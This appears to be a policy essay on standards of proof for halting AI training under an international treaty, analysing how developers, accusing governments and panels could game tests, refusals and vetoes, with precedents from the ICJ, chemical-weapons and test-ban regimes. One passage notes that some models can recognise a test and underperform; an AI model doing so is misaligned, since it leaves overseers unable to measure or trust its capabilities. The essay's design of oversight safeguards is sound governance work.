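Suppose a clause requires training to stop only if there is clear and convincing evidence, meaning a probability of at least 75%, that a model can give serious help with a weapon. To continue training, the developer only has to keep the panel's probability estimate below 75%, not show that the model is harmless. It also controls most of the evidence, including the model, the training logs and its own test results.

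Sanchirico and Triantis (2004), who studied how the prospect of fabricated evidence affects contracts, point out that thresholds in burdens of proof create incentives to fabricate. The incentive is strongest near the threshold. Evidence that moves the panel from 74% to 76% sure stops training, while evidence that moves it from 30% to 40% changes nothing. A series of smaller consequences, such as a short pause at 20% and an extension at 50%, reduces what a developer can gain at any one threshold but creates more thresholds to manipulate.

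A developer can mislead a panel by choosing which genuine test results to report. In the invented biology test, the limit is 50 and the standard error is 5.1 points. Under the balance-of-probabilities standard, a single test would stop training about 65% of the time for a model with a true ability of 52. If the developer may run the test three times and submit only the lowest score, training stops only when all three scores exceed 50, which happens about 28% of the time (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65). The treaty can prevent this by requiring developers to register each test before running it and to report every result.

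Developers can also benefit from an imprecise test if the clause adds a guard band above the limit. Doubling the standard error to 10.2 points raises the score needed for a halt from 58.4 to 66.8. Under the inverted "cannot rule out" rule, the same doubling hurts developers because it lowers the highest score at which a model may continue from 41.6 to 33.2. The inverted rule therefore gives developers a reason to pay for careful measurement, which is an advantage when they run the tests themselves.

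A developer may still be tempted to use weak prompts or poor tools, which lower the score itself. Even an honest developer may get a misleadingly low score because, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, some models can recognise a test and may therefore underperform.

A developer can manipulate a numerical limit by passing the test and then connecting the model to tools that make it much more capable. A clause that counts only the score on the day of the test would permit this, so a better clause would require a new test after any substantial change. Staying just under the limit is not manipulation in itself, since the purpose of a limit is to keep people below it.

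### What a refusal is worth

The simplest tactic is to refuse the test. Suppose that, before anyone asks for one, the panel thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is over the line. Suppose also that developers with models over the line refuse testing 80% of the time, and that other developers refuse 20% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Among 100 such developers, the numbers would be:

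| | Refuse | Agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model over the line | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Model under the line | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Of the 38 developers that refuse, 24 have a model over the line, so a refusal raises the probability from 30% to about 63%. That meets the balance of probabilities standard but not the clear and convincing evidence standard.

Under the higher standard, a developer whose model is over the line therefore has an incentive to refuse a test. A test score might make the panel 94% sure that the model is over the line, while a refusal leaves it 63% sure and training continues. Under a 20% standard, the developer has an incentive to agree. The panel could order a halt on its initial 30% suspicion, but agreeing to a test would lower its estimate to about 10% even before the result came in, because only 6 of the 62 developers that agree have a model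 over the line. If drafters raise the standard of proof without changing the rule on refusal, a developer that would have done best by agreeing to a test may do best by refusing.

The 63% depends on why harmless developers refuse. For a refusal alone to raise the probability to 75%, developers over the line would have to refuse seven times as often as harmless ones, instead of four. The treaty can increase that ratio by removing innocent reasons to refuse. If secure testing rooms protected trade secrets well enough to cut the refusal rate among harmless developers from 20% to 10%, a refusal would raise the probability to about 77%.

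A group of governments could also push the ratio the other way by telling all their developers to refuse on grounds of sovereignty. If 60% of harmless developers then refused, a refusal would raise the panel's estimate only from 30% to 36%. Each government could describe its position as a matter of principle, and developers with something to hide would be much harder to identify.

An adverse inference, which treats a refusal as evidence against the party that refuses, can satisfy a 75% standard in this example only if the clause gives the refusal more weight than it naturally has. For instance, the clause could treat a refused test as a failed one unless the developer shows a good reason. A clause that merely allows the panel to "take a refusal into account" adds nothing here, because the refusal is already included in the 63%.

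A default halt is simpler. Training stops if the developer misses the deadline for a test and resumes once the test shows no reason to continue the halt. The panel makes no finding about the model, so it doesn't have to treat 63% as if it were 75%. The 14 harmless developers that refused would lose some time, but each could end the halt by taking the test.

### How courts treat refusal

International judges have been cautious about treating a state's silence as proof. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain could not show who had laid the mines in Albanian waters, so it also argued that Albania must at least have known about them. The International Court of Justice held that the presence of the mines did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for other states, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal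 recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts whom the Court sent to the coast reported that a normal lookout would have noticed the minelaying. The Court concluded that Albania had known. It still required the inferences to leave "no room for reasonable doubt", so it widened the range of evidence Britain could use without lowering the standard of proof. A panel that followed this approach could consider a data centre's power use or a developer's chip purchases when it had no access to the model, but it would still have to reach the level of certainty the treaty required, such as 75%.

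In the same case, the Court asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown the purpose of the warships' passage, and Britain refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events showed. They could manage without the orders because they had good evidence of what the ships had done. An AI panel may have no comparable evidence of what happened inside a data centre. A government could cite this part of *Corfu Channel* to argue that secrecy is a legitimate excuse for withholding evidence, so there is good reason to rule out that excuse in the treaty.

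In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the International Court of Justice addressed Myanmar's non-cooperation at the end of its discussion of evidential weight (paragraphs 128 to 131), separately from the burden and standard of proof. This is consistent with *Corfu Channel*, where lack of access affected what evidence the Court would consider but not who had to prove the case or how sure the judges had to be. The Court's treatment of non-cooperation is therefore weak authority for a default finding, which an AI treaty would have to create in its own text.

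Myanmar had argued earlier that it did not have to prove any innocent explanation for its conduct, because The Gambia had to exclude them all. Just Security's analysis of the burden of proof accepts that Myanmar had no legal duty to produce evidence of another intent, but rejects the argument. A developer could exploit a similar argument by refusing a test, suggesting that its model's high benchmark score came from leaked questions, and leaving the inspectors to disprove this without access to the training data.

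Klamberg argues that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. A capability panel could apply the same two tests to a claim that leaked questions explain a model's score. The developer would have to show some sign of a leak, such as the questions appearing in the model's training data, and the panel would then ask whether a leak could account for the whole score. A model might have seen a tenth of the questions and still have answered the rest correctly.

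Destroyed evidence is harder to deal with than withheld evidence, because a later order to cooperate cannot recover it. At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia's lawyers accused Myanmar of destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killings, according to The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026). They called the usual estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative and cited projections of more than double that. The Court accepted a toll of at least 10,000. If the allegation is correct, the destruction may have lowered the proven death toll, even though Myanmar lost the case.

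A developer might delete the saved copies of a model from the weeks when it crossed the treaty's threshold. The treaty should require developers to keep those copies, and it should treat a missing copy as a refusal to be tested. The Court similarly ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence in 2020, and in 2026 it examined compliance with its 2020 orders separately from the charge of genocide.

### Choosing the burden before the dispute

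Companies often settle such questions in their contracts. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2006) examine commercial contracts that specify who must prove what, and how convincingly, if the parties go to court. They argue that parties can gain from adjusting these procedural rules in advance, as well as from making the substantive terms more precise.

One device they discuss is to decide beforehand which party will be the plaintiff. A landlord's deposit does this, because the landlord can keep the money if the tenant damages the flat, and a tenant who disagrees has to sue. Without a deposit, the landlord would have to sue. A default halt puts the developer in the tenant's position, because it must act to get training restarted. Without a default halt, the inspectors must bring the case, and the developer gains from every week of delay because training continues.

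The contract theory also gives a reason not to define everything precisely. According to Scott and Triantis, if better procedures make litigation more cost-effective, the parties can use more vague terms and leave the court to decide more of what they mean. In an AI treaty, firm rules on access, refusal and deadlines would make it safer to leave "serious help" somewhat open, since the panel would have the evidence it needed to apply the phrase sensibly. Vagueness is much more dangerous if the developer can also withhold the evidence.

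A treaty panel probably can't seize a state's data centres the way a national court can seize the assets of a company that ignores its judgment. The rule on refusal therefore needs a consequence that other governments can impose, such as stopping chip exports to the developer.

### The accuser

A low standard protects the public from a developer that hides evidence, but it also helps a government that wants to slow down a competitor. The Iran snapback set an extremely low standard, requiring only that a state "believes" there has been a serious breach. A reasonable-grounds standard is stricter, but an accuser can often meet it by presenting evidence selectively.

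Suppose ten teams independently test a model whose true ability is 45, below the limit of 50. With a standard error of 5.1 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 53 on average. An accusing government that submits only that score can claim a 71% probability that the model is over the limit, assuming that every level of ability was equally plausible beforehand. If the panel saw all ten scores and they averaged 45, the probability would be about 0.1%. The government would have forged nothing, and its evidence would meet the balance of probabilities as well as the lower standard.

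Evidence from outsiders can also be used selectively. Courthouse News reports that Myanmar's lawyers warned the judges against selective readings of the record. Christopher Staker, who led the team, argued that nobody should assume a campaign group's report supports the fact for which a party cites it. He had an obvious interest in that argument, but a capability panel should likewise read the full test report, including the failed attempts.

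Intelligence evidence is difficult to assess because a government can choose which parts to submit. It may submit an intercepted message in which an engineer calls a model "frighteningly good at virology" but withhold the next one, in which the engineer explains that the test was broken. It can say that releasing the whole exchange would expose its source. The panel could appoint a few experts with security clearance to read the originals in private. If the government refuses, the panel should give the extract little weight, for the same reason that it should not accept an unsupported excuse from a developer.

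Rules on proof also affect how many complaints people bring, so Hay's 1997 economic model of the burden of proof includes the decision to sue. The party that sues almost always bears the burden, apparently to save legal resources. Under an AI treaty, a government could bring a weak complaint just to distract a rival with an investigation. If delaying the rival by 30 days is worth $100 million to the government's own companies, even a small chance of obtaining a halt may justify the legal fees.

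Penalties do little to deter bad-faith complaints when bad faith is hard to prove. If a tribunal can prove it in only one abusive case out of ten, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to outweigh a gain of $100 million. Penalizing every mistaken complaint would be worse, because it would punish governments for using the treaty as the drafters intended. Under a 20% standard, a government that honestly reports a 20% suspicion will be wrong four times out of five.

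A narrower offence would work better. The treaty could require accusers to disclose any evidence they hold that points the other way, and penalize them for hiding it. It is much easier to establish whether a government had the other nine test results in its files than whether it acted in good faith. The treaty could also let the accused government demand the same test for the accuser's most comparable model. That would discourage complaints meant only to slow a competitor, and an accuser with a safe model would have little to fear.

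### The panel itself

A panel with no written standard can look at the evidence, decide which result it wants and then choose a standard that produces it. If a score of 52 makes the panel 65% sure, it can credibly defend either result. Outsiders might detect favouritism if the panel repeatedly used a lower standard against one group of countries, but with three or four cases they could not rule out real differences between them.

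The treaty could let the panel choose the number but require it to announce its choice each January for all the cases it will hear that year. Members would then have to choose before they knew most of the results. This is weaker protection than fixing the number in the treaty, because members might still guess which countries would come before them, but it is stronger than leaving the number open until judgment, because it prevents them from fitting the standard to a particular score.

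A panel can keep the wording of a written standard but apply it differently, as the six joint dissenters accused the majority of doing in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. This is hard to prove, because a court that has quietly lowered its standard may write a judgment very similar to that of a court that trusts better evidence more readily. In that case, Milanovic notes in EJIL: Talk!, the judges found one team of UN investigators even more credible, overall, than similar sources in earlier cases.

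Panel members bound by a precise standard of proof can also exercise discretion over another part of the clause. Thomas (2025) adapts Kaplow's distinction to contracts and treats the vagueness of each term as a matter of degree. A trigger clause can likewise combine a precise standard of proof with a vague description of the capability. A panel that wants to clear a model despite a 75% probability that it gives "serious help" can decide that saving an expert two weeks is not serious. If the drafters also define "serious help", the panel can question the quality of the tests.

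Recording probabilities for every disputed step, and not only for the final finding, makes these moves visible. If a member assigns an 80% probability to the model saving an expert two weeks, but only 10% to this counting as serious help, the disagreement is clearly about what counts as serious help. Members could still invent numbers to suit the result, but it would be harder to do so consistently over several cases, because lawyers for the next developer would compare the figures.

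### Which remedies hold up

A duty to cooperate makes refusal itself a breach. Inspectors can easily prove that a developer missed a deadline or locked a door, even under a high standard of proof, so the penalty matters more than the standard. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. A company with sales of €50 billion would pay at most €1.5 billion, so if it expected a failed test to cost it €2 billion, it would save money by refusing. A default halt removes that option, because a developer that refuses then loses the training time it was trying to protect.

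Independent testing deals with weak tests and selective reporting, but only if the testers are independent of both sides. A developer that can choose its tester will favour a lenient one, and a tester that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A rival government might place its own staff on the team to copy the developer's methods. The inspectorate could assign two teams by lot from an approved list, let each side object to one, and pay them from a common fund. It should also keep some test questions secret, since a developer that knows the whole test can prepare a model for it.

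Review after a fixed period prevents an accuser or a hostile panel from making a temporary halt permanent. But it can also help a developer that refuses to cooperate. If a halt automatically ends after 60 days, the developer can wait and then resume without taking the test. The period should therefore start only when the testers have what they need.

A clause that combines the standard with the rule on refusal might read:

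"If a developer does not complete a required test within 14 days, training shall pause until it does. The pause implies no finding about the model. Within 30 days of the completed test, the panel shall decide whether it is more likely than not that the model has a listed capability. If the panel finds that it is, training shall stop."

Each actor would still look for a way around this wording. A developer might cooperate just enough to claim that the test was complete, so the testers should certify completion, and the developer should have a quick appeal if they withhold the certificate unreasonably. An accuser might ask for one test after another, so the treaty should limit the number of requests per year, with exceptions for new evidence. The panel might also put off its decision. The IAEA's Board did something similar when it found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report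 it to the Security Council until September 2026. If the panel misses its 30-day deadline, the pause should lapse, because by then the developer has done everything the treaty asked of it. This would also give governments that want a halt a strong reason to make the panel vote on time.

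## Which parties would resist each choice

The best evidence of which trigger clauses governments might accept comes from past negotiations over arms inspections. Delegations argued about how many votes an inspection needed, whose evidence counted and who could interpret it, but they seldom mentioned a standard of proof. All three issues affect how strong a suspicion must be before inspectors arrive.

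### Red light, green light

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out unless three quarters of its 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council may stop it only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Negotiators called this a "red light" rule. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a "green light" rule, under which at least 30 of 51 council members must approve an inspection.

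A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 OPCW council members vote to stop it, whereas a test-ban inspection needs at least 30 votes in favor. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada (2006) points out in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that members who abstain or stay away in effect support a chemical inspection. Under the test-ban rule, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against the inspection.

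In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the chemical weapons talks described the rival positions on inspections. Some delegations wanted the Council to have no say before an inspection began. Others wanted two thirds of its members to approve each inspection, and still others thought only a consensus should be able to stop one. Proposals for how much time a state should get to prepare ranged from a few hours to six months.

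The note does not name the delegations. *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, India's authority for the convention, records that the United States proposed mandatory challenge inspections in its 1984 draft. The Soviet Union resisted until 1987. Once it agreed, foreign inspections of American sites became a real prospect, and by 1991 the United States was seeking more protection for its own secret facilities. China and a group of developing countries wanted the Council to have more control.

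China took a similar position on nuclear testing. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), written during the talks, China, India and Pakistan preferred to require two thirds or even three quarters of the votes for an inspection. The United States wanted at least a short first stage to start automatically, so that inspectors could collect evidence before it disappeared. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* describes possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm late in the talks. The final threshold of 30 votes followed a deal between China and the United States and is halfway between a simple majority of 26 and a two-thirds majority of 34.

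Neither rule has been tested in practice. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, and *A new look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that no inspection is possible until it does. No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, although Robert Mathews, a former adviser to Australia's delegation, recalls that some people in 1992 expected three or four requests a year. Governments have mostly raised their suspicions in private.

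A trigger clause that is easy to meet may still go unused if only governments can invoke it, because a government that invokes it has to accuse another in public and may turn out to be wrong. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting the inspectorate open a case itself.

### Whose evidence counts

The test-ban treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors. Delegations disagreed about whether a state could also base an inspection request on its own satellites and other intelligence. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted to allow this, with support from the Western and Eastern European groups. China, India and Pakistan opposed it. Opponents feared that states with better equipment would use it in a discriminatory way, according to an article-by-article analysis of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website.

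China had also asked for international satellites and electromagnetic pulse detectors in the shared network. This suggests it objected less to satellite evidence than to evidence only its rivals could collect. Most delegations thought the extra equipment unnecessary or too expensive. The final treaty lets a state base a request on national technical information if it obtained that information in line with international law.

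France suggested a compromise that would suit an AI treaty. An inspection request based only on national intelligence would need a vote in favor, while one based on international data would go ahead unless the council stopped it. In an AI treaty, a score from the treaty's own testers could start a pause automatically, while an intercepted message supplied by a rival government could require a vote first. This would give governments a reason to let the testers in, because otherwise the only evidence about their models might come from foreign spies.

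The two sides largely reversed positions on who should interpret the sensor data. The United States wanted the treaty's data centre only to process and distribute it. Most non-aligned countries wanted the centre to analyse it, because they could not afford to do so themselves. Germany also favoured expert screening at the centre, arguing that it would be absurd for every state to pay for the same work. Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably have the same argument, because the United States and China can test models themselves, while most governments would depend on the panel's estimate.

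Nearly everyone wanted to keep the final judgment political. The test-ban negotiators agreed that states, not technical staff, should decide whether a state had broken the treaty. The chemical weapons draft left out a formal decision after an inspection because such a decision "could be misused as a verdict in the public domain". Governments that share this view may resist any panel that publishes a finding, whatever its standard of proof.

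The negotiations on biological weapons failed altogether. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. By 2001 negotiators had drafted a protocol to add declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would do little to catch cheats but would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk. American drug companies had also lobbied against intrusive visits.

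The American refusal of the biological weapons protocol is the closest precedent for AI, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, private companies own much of it, and inspectors may struggle to tell which it is being used for. The United States objected that inspections would produce little useful evidence, and a lower or higher standard of proof would not have answered that objection. Commercial interests do not fully explain the refusal, since the European Union supported the protocol despite having a large drug industry.

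### A standard the investigators chose

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no standard of proof for identifying who carried out a chemical attack, so two successive teams investigating attacks in Syria's civil war chose their own. The first, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of that team's mandate in November 2017.

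In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify who carried out chemical attacks. Its new Investigation and Identification Team chose "reasonable grounds to believe" as its standard of proof. In April 2020 it concluded under that standard that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a member state, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020).

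In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed and resolve the problems with its original declaration, as Al-Bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes dilemma* (2020) explains. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

Syria denied the attacks and called the team's conclusions fabricated. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the team had relied on samples and witnesses from Syria's opponents without visiting the sites. The team replied that international fact-finding bodies commonly use its standard of proof, and stressed that it was not a court and could not make a final finding of non-compliance.

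Russia's argument about the Security Council has some support. War on the Rocks notes that the convention's negotiators did not intend the OPCW to be a coercive body, and expected the Council to deal with most cases of fundamental non-compliance. But Russia has a veto there, so accepting its argument would probably have meant that nobody assigned blame. The complaint about remote evidence is weaker because Syria refused to let the team in.

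A better objection is that the members relied on the team's findings when they suspended Syria. The team had said its findings were not final, and no other body had tested them against a higher standard. In the members' defence, Syria had also missed the 90-day deadline, which was a separate breach and easy to establish. An AI treaty that lets its staff report findings based on reasonable grounds should specify which measures can follow from such a report alone.

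Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Three months later, Syria's new foreign minister told the OPCW's Council that his government would destroy whatever remained of the chemical weapons programme. Neither the convention nor the team's standard of proof had changed. Assad's government had fought the findings, which implicated it, but the new government had good reasons to accept them.

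### Likely positions on an AI trigger

No government appears to have said publicly what standard of proof it would accept for a capability trigger. The middle column of this table is therefore inferred from the documented conduct listed in the right-hand column.

| Party | What it would probably resist | Documented conduct |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A foreign body that can halt American training, especially under an inverted standard | Ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction; rejected the 2001 protocol |
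| China | A low standard that a rival can meet with its own intelligence | Opposed such evidence in the test-ban talks and sought a high voting threshold |
| European Union | Silence, or a standard higher than the one in its own law | Gave its regulator powers based on suspicion and concern |
| States without frontier developers | Any standard that only the United States and China apply | Many sought council seats and shared analysis in earlier talks |
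| Leading developers | An inverted standard for halts | Use low standards for their own safeguards |
| The finding body's staff | A standard they cannot meet without full access | Chose reasonable grounds in Syria |

**The United States** accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946 but withdrew that acceptance after the Court agreed in 1984 to hear Nicaragua's case against it. It joined the Genocide Convention only with a reservation requiring its specific consent before anyone can sue it there under that treaty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, consists of voluntary commitments. Under the accord, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

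The American government evidently accepts outside scrutiny of its companies' models, and it published no standard of proof when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them in June 2026. It would probably object less to a low standard than to someone else applying it. It might even want a low standard for inspections in China.

**The People's Republic of China** has never accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and in 1972 it disowned the Nationalist government's 1946 acceptance. Its reservation to the Genocide Convention also rejects the Court's jurisdiction. It refused to take part in the Philippines' South China Sea arbitration, and it rejects the 2025 snapback of UN sanctions on Iran.

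China's recent statements on AI are more favourable to strict rules. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

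Those statements concern the danger and China's own rules, not findings by an international panel. China might accept a precautionary standard in principle but still dispute whose evidence could satisfy it, as it did in the test-ban talks.

**The European Union** would probably resist a high standard of proof. Its regulator can already ask a developer to reduce a risk on the basis of "serious and substantiated concern". If a treaty panel required clear and convincing evidence and then cleared a model, the developer would cite that result against the European Commission. The EU also has few developers near the frontier, so it can expect to make accusations more often than it faces them. A treaty that set no standard would be awkward for the EU too, because EU courts review the Commission's decisions and might ask which standard the panel had applied. Most EU members accept the compulsory jurisdiction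 of the International Court of Justice, although France does not.

**States without frontier developers** would share the harm from a dangerous model but little of the profit, so they have reason to want a low standard. Some may hope to build their own industry later, and many will distrust evidence they cannot check. They would probably prefer a written standard that international staff apply, with published reasons. They would also want seats on the body that decides. The planned chemical weapons council grew from about 30 members to 40 during the 1992 talks, largely because so many governments wanted a fair chance to serve.

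**Developers'** interests depend on their competitive position. A company with the leading model would lose most from an inverted standard, while a company a year behind might welcome one because the halt would reach its rival first. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would relax an AI limit, regardless of the condition's purpose, and warns that others may spend money to keep the limit in place. Most companies would probably prefer a written standard to a treaty that doesn't state one, because they could plan around it.

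**The finding body's staff** need a standard they can meet with the access they get. If the standard is too high, a state can block a finding by refusing access, and a standard that is too low makes the staff look like a tool of whoever made the complaint. Their jobs may also be at risk. In 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Staff in that position would have good reason to want a written standard, because they could cite the treaty when a powerful government disliked a finding.

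### Accuser and accused

A state wants a high standard of proof if it expects to be accused and a low one if it expects to accuse others. Most large states could end up in either position.

The expected-cost formula can show how this affects their preferences. Suppose a government loses 9 units if a panel needlessly halts a domestic developer, 1 unit if the panel needlessly halts a foreign developer, and 5 units if the panel misses a dangerous model, whoever built it. The government has to choose one standard for all cases, so it uses the average loss from a needless halt.

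| Chance that its own developer is the one accused | Average cost of a needless halt | Standard it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 64% |
| 80% | 7.4 | 60% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 34% |
| 0% | 1.0 | 17% |

If one government is certain to be the accused and the other the accuser, their preferred standards are 47 percentage points apart. If one has an 80% chance of being the accused and the other has a 20% chance, the gap falls to 26 points. If each expects to be the accused half the time, they prefer the same standard.

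Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, an American model would usually reach a given threshold first, which gives the United States more reason to want a high standard for the first case. But seven months is a short lead and a treaty might last for decades, so either country could be ahead when most of the cases arise. This uncertainty is an argument for settling the standard before any particular model is close to the threshold.

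The chemical weapons talks fit this account fairly well. The United States wanted almost unlimited inspections when it was thinking mainly about Soviet sites, but it wanted more protection for its own sites once it had to consider them. Under the resulting compromise, inspections are hard to stop, but the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers.

The 2001 protocol shows that uncertainty about whether they will be accuser or accused does not always lead states to agree on a standard. The United States expected inspections to burden its own laboratories while missing violations elsewhere. A government with that view has no reason to accept a low standard in exchange for the ability to use it against others. Better tests might change its mind, but a different standard of proof probably would not.

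### Two vetoes in place of a standard

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offers the United States and China a different kind of protection by making them the only initial members of its Executive Council. The Council needs consensus to act, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

The drafters justify the vetoes by the two countries' power over AI. Although they do not present the vetoes as a substitute for a standard of proof, the vetoes would often work as one in practice, because each government could decide privately how sure it had to be. The treaty would not need to reconcile their standards. If the governments disagreed, the result would depend on what they were deciding.

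| Decision | Who must agree | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large monitored training run | Inspectors from both countries | Training does not start |
| Pause a run that has started | The technical body, unless either country vetoes the order | Training continues |
| Inspect a suspected site | Both countries | No inspection |
| Find that a state broke the treaty | Both countries | No finding |
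| Take protective action, including force | Any one member of the treaty | The action may go ahead |

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, China thinks there is a 70% chance, and each would stop training above 50%. The outcome then depends on whether the run has started, because China's inspectors can refuse to approve a new run, while the United States can veto a pause in one already under way.

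The draft does not prevent a government from vetoing a pause of its own developer's training run, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the state requesting an inspection and the state to be inspected from voting on it. Letting governments veto such pauses would probably make the treaty easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but neither could count on it to stop the other's most dangerous project.

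With a written standard, the two governments could at least argue about whether the evidence met it. The draft does not require reasons for a veto, so other governments could not tell whether the evidence was weak or the vetoing government was protecting a company. The blocked government could still use the last row of the table, which requires only "credible evidence". It could then be deciding whether to attack a data centre over a dispute that a technical panel might have settled.

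The vetoes protect only the United States and China. If those two agreed, they could leave in place a pause order against a French or Indian developer, however weak the evidence. France and India would have no vote unless the Council admitted them, so they have more reason than the United States or China to insist on a written standard.

A possible compromise would remove the veto from the first 30 days of a pause and keep it for any extension. The first pause would require reasonable grounds, and a government that vetoed an extension would have to publish its reasons and its estimate of the danger. The American proposal in the test-ban talks similarly had an automatic first stage and a decision before the longer one. A 30-day pause would give the testers time to examine a saved copy of the model, and neither country would give up control over a long halt.

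Both countries would still dislike losing the power to protect their own developers for those 30 days. They accepted a comparable limit when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which neither country acting alone can block an inspection of its own sites. But in 1998 the US Congress authorised the president to refuse any such inspection that might threaten national security, and it could well respond to an AI treaty in the same way.
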